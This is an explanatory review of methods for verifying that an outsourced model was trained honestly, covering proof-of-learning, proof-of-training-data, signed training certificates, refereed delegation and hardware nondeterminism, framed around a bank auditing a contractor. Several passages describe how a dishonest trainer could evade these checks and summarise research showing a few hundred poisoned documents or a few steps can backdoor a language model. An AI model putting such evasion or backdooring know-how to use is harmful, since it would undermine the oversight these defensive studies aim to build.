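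A different approach does not require the training data. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security, August 2025) observes that an honest sequence of checkpoints contains a lot of information about the data that produced it. The verifier constructs a small set of artificial examples that moves the weights along nearly the same path as the recorded one. It then trains new models on these examples and tests them on real data. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier favors the party whose record yields the most accurate new models.

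Behind this is a theorem about *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If $D$ is the honest trainer's data and $T$ its sequence of checkpoints, and $D^M$ and $T^M$ are the forger's, then for one of the two broad types of forgery they consider,

$$I(D; T) > I(D^M; T^M)$$

The proof assumes that the forger uses less computation than an honest trainer, that no training method can reach the model with less computation than honest training unless it uses the stolen weights, and that finding data to produce a desired update takes more computation than calculating the update. These assumptions are plausible for thieves, but they include much of what the 2021 scheme failed to prove.

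Chang and colleagues tested the method on three small image classifiers and two datasets, with seven forged records in each case. With the largest artificial sets (500 or 1,000 images), new models from the honest record were always more accurate than those from the best forgery, by a factor of 1.07 to 1.41. With only 100 images on the simpler dataset, at least one forgery did better than the honest record for every network. The margin grew with larger networks and harder data, which is encouraging, but they didn't test language models. They also say a court would need a stricter proof that the implementation is secure. The method is of little use to the bank, which has one record and no rival claimant's to compare it with. A record of real training with a few poisoned examples would also contain plenty of information about the real data.

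Liu and Sharma come closest to a system for large models. Their software takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much smaller one and hashing the result. Changing only a few weights alters the fingerprint. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared update between steps. After recording each step, the software decides at random whether to replay it, with a probability of 1%. In a test with a 2-billion-weight model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

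The chance of catching at least one of $m$ false steps is then $1 - 0.99^m$. If 250 poisoned documents each affect a different step, the chance is 92%, but if they all fall within ten steps, it is under 10%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of harmful amounts of poisoning in experiments that spread the tampering evenly over the run.

The low overhead also depends on running the replay on the trainer's own machine, under the control of a scrambled program that holds the signing keys. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate, copy or alter this program, and they call this an engineering assumption. A cryptographic proof could take its place, but would be slower. They also count an abandoned run as a failure, so that a trainer can't keep restarting until the random checks miss its false steps.

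### What a successful replay would tell the bank

Suppose the bank applies the 2021 scheme to Snoogle's classifier and every replay succeeds. The bank then has good evidence that, in the segments it checked, the declared recipe and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, within the tolerance. Each segment starts exactly where the previous one ended, so any undeclared update must fall inside a segment, where a replay could expose it.

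But the bank checked only the largest updates, and sabotage can be as small as the accidental bug at ByteDance. Choosing segments at random would remove this bias, but the bank would probably still miss sabotage that was confined to a few steps or that made changes smaller than the tolerance.

The scheme doesn't protect the bank against a trainer who chose the randomness, because the test of the initial weights can't expose a cryptographic backdoor. Keeping the random choices secret helps an honest trainer in an ownership dispute, but it lets Snoogle cheat in outsourced training, so the bank is better off with assigned seeds.

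The bank can easily check that it received the model that was trained by comparing its file with the last checkpoint, provided that Snoogle hasn't quantized the model. The scheme mostly doesn't cover whether the recipe and data were acceptable. It restricts the trainer to a list of accepted algorithms, but training on poisoned data still produces a valid transcript.

A customer who needs to know which data produced the weights needs more than evidence that work was done. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) requires that the prover be unable, "even given a large amount of time", to find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. Unlike the 2021 cost guarantee, this condition is meant to hold against a trainer willing to spend more than honest training costs.

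## Proving which data was used

A hospital that needs to know whether a contractor trained on the records of patients who refused consent is asking about the data, and evidence of work doesn't answer that. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud define a *proof-of-training-data* as a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Let $D^*$ be the data the trainer really used and $W^*$ the weights it delivered. If the trainer names $D^*$, the verifier must accept with probability at least $1-\delta_1$. If the trainer names any other dataset, then whatever settings $M$ and supporting evidence $J$ it offers,

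$$\Pr[\,V(D, M, J, W^*) \text{ rejects}\,] \ge 1-\delta_2 \qquad \text{for every } D \ne D^*$$

and this has to hold against every attacker whose computations are feasible at all.

This definition is stricter than that of proof-of-learning, which only has to stop forgeries that take less compute than honest training. Any protocol that meets the stricter definition therefore also works as proof-of-learning.

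A trainer can lie about its data in two ways. It can look for a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights, or it can invent checkpoints that training on the named dataset would never produce. Choi and colleagues offer a tool against each, but they call these tools heuristics and don't prove that they satisfy the definition. Taken literally, the definition requires the verifier to notice a single swapped record, which a verifier who does much less work than the trainer will almost certainly miss. Choi and colleagues therefore focus on lies about a substantial share of the data.

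### A seed computed from the dataset

Several published forgeries of proof-of-learning relied on the forger's freedom to choose convenient starting weights, or to design training examples with the current weights in view. Choi and colleagues remove much of this freedom by computing the random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training examples, $\circ$ means joining end to end, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the examples, and which examples the trainer must leave out of training so the verifier can use them for comparison.

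If a bank's dataset has a million loan records, changing one digit in one record produces a new seed, which reshuffles all the records and changes the starting weights. A trainer who wants to claim a slightly different dataset was used would have to reach the same final weights from different starting weights, with the records in a different order. The trainer also has to fix every example before knowing what the weights will be when training reaches it.

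The argument that this is practically impossible is informal. Swapping units in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes. Ten units have 3.6 million arrangements, each a different set of weights, and real layers have far more units. Training from a random start could end near any of these arrangements, so there is almost no chance of reaching a particular one by luck, provided they lie far enough apart. Choi and colleagues leave open when that condition holds. It fails for some linear models, which reach almost the same weights wherever training starts, so the seed might not protect a bank that uses a very simple scoring formula.

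The number $r$ is there to let an honest trainer run several experiments on the same data, but it also leaves a loophole. Because $r$ has about 4.3 billion possible values, Snoogle could again try thousands of them and keep the version that approves its friend. The bank should therefore pick $r$ itself.

Deriving the seed from the data also requires the data to exist before training begins. If the data arrives in large portions, the trainer can compute a new seed for each. But the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can hash those attempts in advance.

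### Testing what the model remembers

The seed tells the verifier in which order the trainer should have used the data. To check that it did, the verifier could replay the run, but replaying even one segment out of 18 repeats more than 5% of the training. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test, which relies on the fact that a network does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it has never seen. They measure this *memorisation* of an example $d$ by a checkpoint $W$ as

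$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W)$$

where $D_v$ is the set of held-out examples and $L$ the loss. If the average loss on held-out texts is 3.20 and the loss on one training text is 3.05, the memorisation of that text is 0.15. If it was only 0.02 at the previous checkpoint, it rose by 0.13 during the segment in between, which fits the trainer's claim that it used the text there.

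One text could show such a rise by chance, so the verifier samples many texts from the segment and counts how many show a rise larger than the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order is false, each text has about an even chance of exceeding that median, and 65 or more of 100 sampled texts would do so only about 0.2% of the time.

The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped, since skipped examples should look like held-out ones. Take the threshold below which the lowest tenth of the held-out examples fall. If only 2% of the supposedly used examples fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about a fifth of them:

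$$\text{share skipped} \le \frac{\text{share of claimed examples below the threshold}}{\text{share of held-out examples below the threshold}} = \frac{2\%}{10\%} = 20\%$$

This is an upper bound, so a high value doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything. It tells the verifier which segments to replay.

For their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run had 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. Memorisation of each segment's data was on average highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly faded. A sample of 1% of the data was enough to see this. The tests need about four loss calculations per sampled example, each costing a third as much as training on it, so the total is

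$$4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the cost of training. Any replays come on top.

They also examined Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, it was still visible in the model with 1 billion weights, even in a sample of only 0.1% of the data, but it was faint in the smallest model, which had 70 million. This is encouraging for checking large models, although the models tested were all far smaller than today's largest.

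### Missing data is easier to notice than extra data

The memorisation test exposed invented checkpoints, because they showed no sign of memorising the data they had supposedly just been trained on. It also exposed a transcript that joined two different runs, because the later part showed no memorisation of data from the earlier part. The upper bound distinguished honest segments from those where the trainer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

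Extra data is harder to detect because the verifier can't test whether a model has memorised examples that the verifier doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more web text or 5% more computer code. The memorisation test detected neither. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and a replay confirmed that something was wrong.

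Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would also escape these checks, and that their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. The hospital faces a similar problem to the copyright holder, since a few hundred forbidden records among millions are a small addition. So the protocol works best against a trainer who lies about a large part of its data, for instance to hide training on a whole category of dangerous material.

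*OVIG* later tested the memorisation check against a trainer who adjusts the updates to change particular answers. The experiment targeted 100 predictions of a language model with 4 billion weights. The trainer changed 86% of them as intended when there was no check, and the same share when the updates had to stay within the check's limits. The targets were the model's least confident predictions, which made them easy to change, and the experiment left out the replays in Choi and colleagues' full protocol. But the result is consistent with how the check works, because it tests for missing data and the trainer had used all the declared data.

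A contractor may also be unwilling to hand over the training data, code and checkpoints that the verifier needs, because they are confidential. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses*, the September 2026 system by Liu and Sharma, addresses both undeclared data and confidentiality. The trainer's own machine builds up a certificate during the run, and a verifier can later check it without seeing the training text. For every step, the software records:

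1. fingerprints of the weights and of the *optimiser state* (the running averages that the update rule keeps) before the step,
2. hashes of the batch,
3. fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state after the step,
4. a random decision whether to replay the step,
5. the result of the replay, if there was one.

The software uses a hash of the previous records and the current step's claimed result to decide at random whether to replay the step, so the trainer has to commit to a result before it can find out the decision. Each record also contains the hash of the one before it and a signature made with a key that the software uses once and then replaces. If the trainer later altered record 500, the record would no longer match the hash in record 501, and the key needed to sign it again would be gone.

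The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick enough to compute at every step. For example, multiplying a row of three weights, (2, 1, 3), pairwise with a fixed column of numbers, (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), and adding the products gives 3.28. If the trainer secretly changes the first weight to 3, the result becomes 3.88, and the next record no longer fits. But some changes cancel out, so the row (2.64, 0.4, 3) also gives 3.28.

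The real system uses many random columns, which makes cancelling harder. Liu and Sharma prove that with $\ell$ columns, a change has to touch at least $\ell + 1$ weights in a row to leave the fingerprint the same. When the software replays a step, it compares the fingerprints, the complete optimiser state and one weight picked at random. A change that cancels out in the fingerprint and touches few weights could therefore survive even a replay. For the worst case, the theorem only guarantees that

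$$\Pr[\text{a false step goes unnoticed}] \le 1 - p\,\frac{g}{N}$$

apart from a negligible term, where $p$ is the share of steps replayed, $N$ the number of weights and $g$ the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must touch. With $p$ at 1%, 2 billion weights and $g$ at 42, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 2 in 10 billion, which is no protection at all.

The experiments are more reassuring than this bound. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its behaviour on chosen texts while keeping the fingerprint and its behaviour on the training texts unchanged. The fingerprint exposed every altered model they report. But their conclusion that no meaningful change can go undetected is based on these attempts, and someone else might find a better method.

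In the main tests, on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Most of the extra time went into copying the optimiser state and writing the record. The verifier needs little equipment, since it can read the certificate as a stream on a single processor core.

Replaying each chosen step immediately, on the hardware that just ran it, also means that the verifier doesn't need to own machines similar to the trainer's or allow a tolerance wide enough to cover differences between their hardware, as it would with proof-of-learning. In one short test run, training with the software gave exactly the same losses as training without it.

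### Which questions the certificate can answer

With open data and weights, a customer can check both that the trainer used one example and that it left out another. With open weights alone, the customer can check only that the trainer left out particular test questions. For this check, the software hashes every stretch of a fixed number of tokens in each batch, and the verifier hashes the test question the same way and looks for a match. This finds only exact copies. If the trainer had changed a word in every stretch of the question, none of the hashes would match. The hospital could look for the exact text of a patient's record, but it would miss a summary of the same record.

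With open weights, the customer may not see the recipe either. The certificate shows that the same update program was used for the whole run, but not what the program does. If Snoogle's program gives less weight to defaults by one dealer's customers, it does so at every step, and every replay succeeds. Liu and Sharma do limit the program's size, because a large one could contain a hidden training set.

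The certificate also depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that the verifier has the starting weights and could tell by inspecting them if the trainer had hidden a large amount of information there. The white-box backdoors of 2022 show that this assumption can fail for some kinds of model, because their makers tampered only with random numbers that look ordinary. A bank relying on the certificate should generate the starting weights from its own seed or, for fine-tuning, choose a base model it already trusts.

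Sometimes the party asking for proof also has data to keep private. A bank may suspect that a financial start-up trained a model on stolen customer records, but to prove it, the bank would have to show those records to someone. Sharma (2026), *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a Delft master's thesis by a different Sharma, proposes a way to avoid this. The bank publishes a commitment to its records, and the start-up publishes one to its training data. An auditor then checks a cryptographic proof that the start-up trained on the data it committed to, and learns which training examples are among the bank's records without seeing the contents of either dataset.

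The protocol covers only linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest kinds of model. On a public dataset of credit card customers, with 256 examples per batch and 23 details about each customer, the proof took about 3 seconds per training step. The protocol also uses two different commitments to the training data, one for each half of the proof, and doesn't yet force the start-up to put the same data into both.

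### Trusting the program that keeps the record

The certificate is trustworthy only if the trainer can't break the scrambled program that signs the records on the trainer's machine. A trainer who obtained the program's signing keys could sign records of a run that never happened, including records of successful replays, and every hash and signature would still pass the verifier's checks. Replaying more steps wouldn't help, because the trainer could fake those replays too.

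The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the finished software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They didn't commission a full professional security audit, and they describe the test as a minimal exercise and don't claim that the protection is complete. A contractor has physical control of the machine, would have more time, and could hire specialists.

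Whether that matters depends on what is at stake. Liu and Sharma built the system mainly for research, and they run a public leaderboard where scientists can post certified training runs. Someone who wants to exaggerate a result slightly is unlikely to spend months breaking a protected program. Snoogle might spend that long, because its backdoor is worth $100,000. In such cases, a cryptographic proof may be worth using even though it is slower. Another option is to measure the data inside a secure enclave, which means trusting the hardware's maker instead.

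### How many false steps get through

Assume that the protected program holds and that every replay of a false step exposes it. With 1% of steps replayed at random, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ altered steps is then $1 - 0.99^k$, and replaying more steps improves the odds:

| Altered steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
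| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so a hundred altered steps are as likely to be noticed in a run of a thousand steps as in a run of a million. This is good for the verifier if an attacker has to alter more steps in a longer run, but bad if altering a few steps is always enough.

In their tests of undeclared, substituted and missing data, Liu and Sharma spread the changes uniformly over the run, which a saboteur would have no reason to do.

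*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests how few poisoned steps an attacker might need. In one experiment on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, five poisoned steps in a run of 143,000 installed a simple backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The backdoor still worked some of the time after almost a thousand further steps on clean data. If those five steps were undeclared, a verifier who replayed 1% of the steps would have a 4.9% chance of catching any of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to replay about 45% of the run.

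However, Souly and colleagues found that when each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. If so, each kind of backdoor requires a minimum number of false steps, and a verifier who knew that number could set the replay rate to match. The minimum appears to be low for simple backdoors, and nobody has measured it for the kind that would worry a bank.

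### Verified data can still be poisoned

Even a flawless proof of training data would show the bank only which data Snoogle used, and that data may have been poisoned without Snoogle's knowledge.

Souly and colleagues studied how much poisoned training data it takes to backdoor a language model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly's team used. The team trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

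A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share.

So a customer can't count on a large dataset to dilute the poison, and is unlikely to find it by reading samples. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's dataset contains 260 million documents. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, an inspector would need to read about 3.1 million documents picked at random, and would also have to recognise the poison. A plausible-looking loan record with a false outcome doesn't stand out the way gibberish does. Automatic filters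 can search the whole dataset, but they only find the kinds of poison their designers thought to look for.

The number 250 needs to be interpreted cautiously. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it steal data, and the largest model in the study was far smaller than today's frontier systems. Souly and colleagues report that backdoors from their pretraining experiments did not survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. But other researchers have seen backdoors survive that training in larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights, but it didn't test models of commercial size.

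Knowing the exact dataset still helps the bank defend against poisoning. The bank can have the data filtered before training, and the proof then shows that Snoogle used the filtered version.

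## Comparing several trainers and settling disputes

A bank that has chosen its own data and recipe can also give the same job to a second provider and compare the results. The bank needs no training hardware for this, and Snoogle doesn't have to run a protected program. But paying two providers for the whole run at least doubles the price, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat less of the training, or to learn more from repeating all of it.

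### Giving the same stretch to several providers

In their 2025 paper on replicated execution, Jia and colleagues divide a training run into *sub-runs* of a fixed number of steps. One provider, the primary server, trains the whole model and returns the weights after each sub-run. For some randomly chosen sub-runs, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to other providers.

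Comparing the returned weights directly is unreliable because honest providers may get different weights by shuffling the data differently, and a malicious one can lower its learning rate to keep its weights close to the shared starting point. Jia and colleagues therefore compare how the models behave, using a measure called Zest. It hides random parts of reference images and uses each model's labels for what is left to work out which parts the model relies on. Two models are close if they rely on the same parts.

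With 16 providers there are 120 pairs of models. If eight providers are honest, 28 of those pairs consist of two honest models. The distances between the models in these 28 pairs should be nearly equal, because honest models differ only by chance, whereas each malicious provider teaches its model something extra. The client sorts all 120 distances and finds the 28 consecutive distances with the smallest spread. It then tests whether seven of the primary server's distances could belong to the same group. If not, it concludes that the primary server cheated.

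Jia and colleagues ran 15 trials of this kind with image classifiers. Each trial had eight honest providers and eight malicious ones, and each malicious provider used a different backdoor. The method classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly (99.6%). It caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest one. In a smaller trial, five providers fine-tuned a language model to sort news articles, and the method classified all five correctly. But Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no comparable measure for models that generate text.

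The method assumes that the client knows roughly what share of the providers is honest, and that the malicious ones don't collude or plant the same backdoor. It also needs about six honest providers for its statistical test to be reliable. For a client with only three providers, Jia and colleagues suggest sending the same job to each of them five times and treating the results as coming from 15 providers. If one of the three is malicious, its five models share a backdoor, which breaks the assumption about collusion. The method still identified the malicious provider, because ten of the 15 models were honest. If at least half had been malicious, it could have blamed the wrong providers.

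The cost depends on how much of the run the client replicates. Suppose it replicates a share $P$ of the steps and uses $n$ providers. An attacker who tampers with a single step then faces a chance $P$ that other providers repeat that step, and the client pays for

$$(n-1) \times P$$

extra training runs. With three providers, a 50% chance costs as much as one more full run. With 16 providers, even a 5% chance adds 75% to the cost. The odds are somewhat better in practice, because a model may forget a backdoor that the attacker plants early and doesn't reinforce.

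Jia and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about Zest and trained their models to imitate an honest one, but none succeeded. However, when *OVIG* used the same targeted attack as against the memorisation check, one malicious provider among seven changed 64% of its chosen predictions and still passed a test similar to Zest. This suggests that a test which allows for honest variation can miss small, targeted changes. It doesn't overturn the results for image classifiers, because the predictions were again easy ones to change and Zest was not designed for language models.

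### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

If honest providers always produced exactly the same weights, the client wouldn't need statistics or an honest majority. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) apply *refereed delegation*, an idea they credit to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, to machine learning. Two providers each do the whole job. If their final weights match, the client accepts them. If the weights differ, at least one provider is wrong, and the client or another referee can find out which with little computing power.

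Suppose that Snoogle and a rival both train the bank's classifier for 1,024 steps. Each provider hashes its weights after every step and commits to the whole list with a Merkle tree. They started from the same weights, but their final hashes differ. The bank asks both for the hash after step 512. The two hashes match, so the bank looks at the second half. The hashes after step 768 differ, which leaves steps 513 to 768. Since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, ten such questions reduce the disagreement to a single step:

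| Question | Hashes after step | Match? | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | no | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | yes | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | no | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | yes | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | yes | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | yes | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | yes | 4 |
| 9 | 702 | no | 2 |
| 10 | 701 | no | 1 |

The providers agree on the weights after step 700 but not after step 701. The bank obtains the weights from step 700, checks them against the agreed hash and runs step 701 itself, which is less than a thousandth of the training. If the hash of its result matches the rival's, Snoogle reported a false result for that step.

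Neither provider can change its answers during the search, because the Merkle root fixed all the hashes beforehand. A provider that refuses to answer loses. The search always ends at a step where the providers agreed before and disagreed after, even if the two histories separate and meet again several times, and an honest provider is right about every such step.

The bank therefore needs only one honest provider, and it will catch Snoogle even if Snoogle altered only one step. Recomputing ten random steps out of 1,024 would catch that change only 1% of the time. But the guarantee fails if both providers cheat. If their results differ, the bank will expose one of them and accept the other's false weights. If both return the same false weights, no dispute arises.

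For a large model, even one step may be too much for the referee to recompute, because the weights alone can take up many gigabytes. Arun and colleagues therefore continue the search inside the step to find the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, where the providers' reported results differ. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

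Hashing after every step is also slow. For a model with 8 billion weights, each hash took about 15 seconds. Providers can instead save, say, 32 checkpoints during the run. After a disagreement, they repeat only the 32-step stretch where their results began to differ and hash every step of it. This settles the dispute in the example in two rounds instead of ten, and each provider repeats about 3% of its training.

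### Why honest providers get different numbers

Refereed delegation breaks down if two honest providers can get different results, and ordinary computer arithmetic makes this likely. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The order matters:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \;\to\; 100 + 0.4 \;\to\; 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \;=\; 100 + 0.8 \;\to\; 101$$

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores, and different types of GPU split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, fixed the random seed and the software version and switched on every deterministic setting. Runs on the same type of GPU then matched exactly, but three types of GPU still produced three different models.

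If two honest providers used different GPUs, their hashes might differ as early as the first step. The search would lead the bank to that step, and the bank's own machine might produce a hash that matches neither provider's. The bank could avoid this by requiring everyone to use the same type of GPU, but then fewer providers could check each other.

Making training exactly repeatable slows it down, even on one type of GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), whose blueprint in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* requires this repeatability, put the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. The slowdown can be much larger when several GPUs share the work within each layer, as is common for very large models, because the GPUs must constantly add up their partial results and the available deterministic settings reduce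 the speed of that communication by 64% to 89%. They propose writing special software for this case.

### Making the results match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues get different GPUs to produce the same results by controlling rounding. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the small differences between GPUs. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer keeps a log of which way it rounded these borderline values, and the auditor who repeats the run copies those choices.

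The auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor gets 3.0001, copying "up" would give the auditor 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values close enough to the borderline between rounding up and rounding down.

With this method, training runs matched exactly across all three types of GPU. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, but the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries. Arun and colleagues object that differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay small enough for rounding to remove them.

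A dishonest trainer could also choose the borderline directions to suit itself. Twenty free choices in one step allow about a million results, and the trainer could keep the one it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every version comes from the correct data and settings, and the differences are smaller than those caused by shuffling the data. But the trainer might still be able to get one borderline loan applicant approved, much as it could by trying thousands of seeds. Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

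Arun and colleagues instead rewrote the basic operations so that every GPU adds numbers in the same order. The GPU can still compute the many separate sums in a matrix multiplication at the same time, but it works through each one from beginning to end. This method needs no log and leaves the trainer no rounding choices. It slows the GPU down, especially for small models, which give it fewer sums to work on at once. The software supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, so it can't yet handle the large runs that customers are most likely to outsource.

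### Accepting small differences

Providers could also keep their ordinary software if the verifier knew how much honest results can differ. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, set such limits for each operation in two ways. One is a mathematical worst case. If a computer adds $n$ numbers $x_i$, its result $\hat s$ differs from the true sum $s$ by at most

$$|\hat s - s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|$$

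where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. A sum of 1,000 numbers of size 1 could be off by about 0.06. Rounding errors rarely all point in the same direction, so a version that treats them as independent gives a limit of about 0.0075.

The other way is to measure how much the results differ between GPUs. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU and multiplied the differences by three for safety. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

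In a dispute, the parties search for the first operation whose results differ by more than the measured limits allow. If the provider's result also exceeds the theoretical limit, the provider loses. Otherwise a committee recomputes the operation and votes, using the measured limits. The votes matter because an attacker who stayed within the version of the theoretical limits that treats errors as independent could change the next word of an 8-billion-weight model in up to 2.4% of attempts. Under the measured limits, no attempt succeeded. The bank therefore has to trust a majority of the committee, whereas refereed delegation needs only one honest provider.

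Yao and colleagues tested the method only on running finished models, but they describe how to extend it to training by searching first for the disputed step and then for the disputed operation inside it. In their tests, errors didn't build up from one layer to the next. However, training feeds the result of each step into the next one thousands of times, so small permitted errors might still add up.

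*OVIG* describes a system built for training, in which the provider commits to its weights at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps, and a committee replays some randomly chosen intervals. Using the same batch, the committee compares the gradient at the provider's recorded endpoint with the gradient at its own. Gradients can reveal changes that the update rule has made hard to see in the weights. The committee looks at the whole range of differences because a single average could hide a large change in a few places.

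The limits come from honest replays on ten types of GPU. The committee detected every shortcut in the intervals it replayed, including leaving out a tenth of each batch. It also stopped the targeted attack that had got past the Zest-style test. When the verifier compared only the overall distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, the same attack changed all of its chosen predictions at an interval of 2,000 steps.

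These results don't cover the intervals that nobody replays. A million-step run has 500 intervals, and a 5% audit replays 25 of them. A saboteur who tampers with only one interval can alter up to 2,000 steps and still escape detection 95% of the time. Attacks on the optimiser state are outside the system's scope.

Limits measured in the wrong setting can also fail honest providers. In the worst case tested, limits measured on one dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on another. If such errors were independent, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 24% of the time. The bank should therefore have the limits measured on its own data.

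The reported costs differ widely:

| Work | Models tested | Types of GPU | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50 (23 million weights), GPT-2 (117 million) | 3 | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | DistilBERT (66 million), Llama (1 and 8 billion) | 4 | 67% for training the 1-billion model on an A100, 374% on an older T4; 126% for fine-tuning the 8-billion model |
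| Yao and colleagues | Four models, up to 8 billion; no training | 4 | 0.3%; a dispute costs the challenger about 0.4 to 1.2 runs of the model on one input |
| *OVIG* | Four models, up to 4 billion; fine-tuning | 10 | 14.3%, including a 5% audit |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The figures for controlled rounding and reproducible operations leave out the cost of the second provider. If two providers each take 67% longer, the bank pays for about 3.3 times as much computing as in one unchecked run. The 14.3% figure includes the committee's work, but it is a projection for a million-step run that adjusts only 25 million of the model's weights.

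### Who checks, and who pays

Several of these systems are *optimistic*, meaning the customer accepts the result unless someone challenges it. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a client who notices suspicious behaviour asks an auditor to repeat the run. This may work against a contractor who trained the model too little. But the bank has no reason to suspect Snoogle's classifier, so it should order the audit before using it.

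The auditor could be a non-profit organisation or a competing provider. A competitor has the necessary hardware and a motive to find mistakes. It also has a motive to invent them, but it would have to name the step it disputes, and a judge could recompute that step and penalise a false accusation. However, the bank would have to give its customers' loan records to another company. If the job is to fine-tune a proprietary model, the auditor would also need the model's weights, which its owner may refuse to share.

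Yao and colleagues let challengers check results at their own expense and reward them with part of the cheater's forfeited deposit. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and catching a cheater earns $20,000. Checking is then profitable only if more than 5% of providers cheat. Once cheating becomes rarer than that, challengers lose money and stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again. Yao and colleagues therefore add random audits, which users fund through their fees. A false result that is neither challenged nor audited becomes final when the time for objections runs out.

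The deposit also has to be large enough to deter cheating. In *OVIG*, it must exceed

$$\frac{S + (1-p)V}{p-f} - R$$

where $S$ is what the provider saves by cheating, $V$ its private profit from the tampering, $p$ the chance of detection, $f$ the chance of rejecting an honest provider, and $R$ the payment for the job. In the paper's own example, a deposit of about $500 is enough for a 5% audit. But suppose Snoogle confines a backdoor worth $100,000 to one interval, so that $p$ is 5%, and let $f$ be 0.5%. Leaving aside $S$ and $R$, the deposit would have to be about $2.1 million, which few contractors would put up for a loan classifier.

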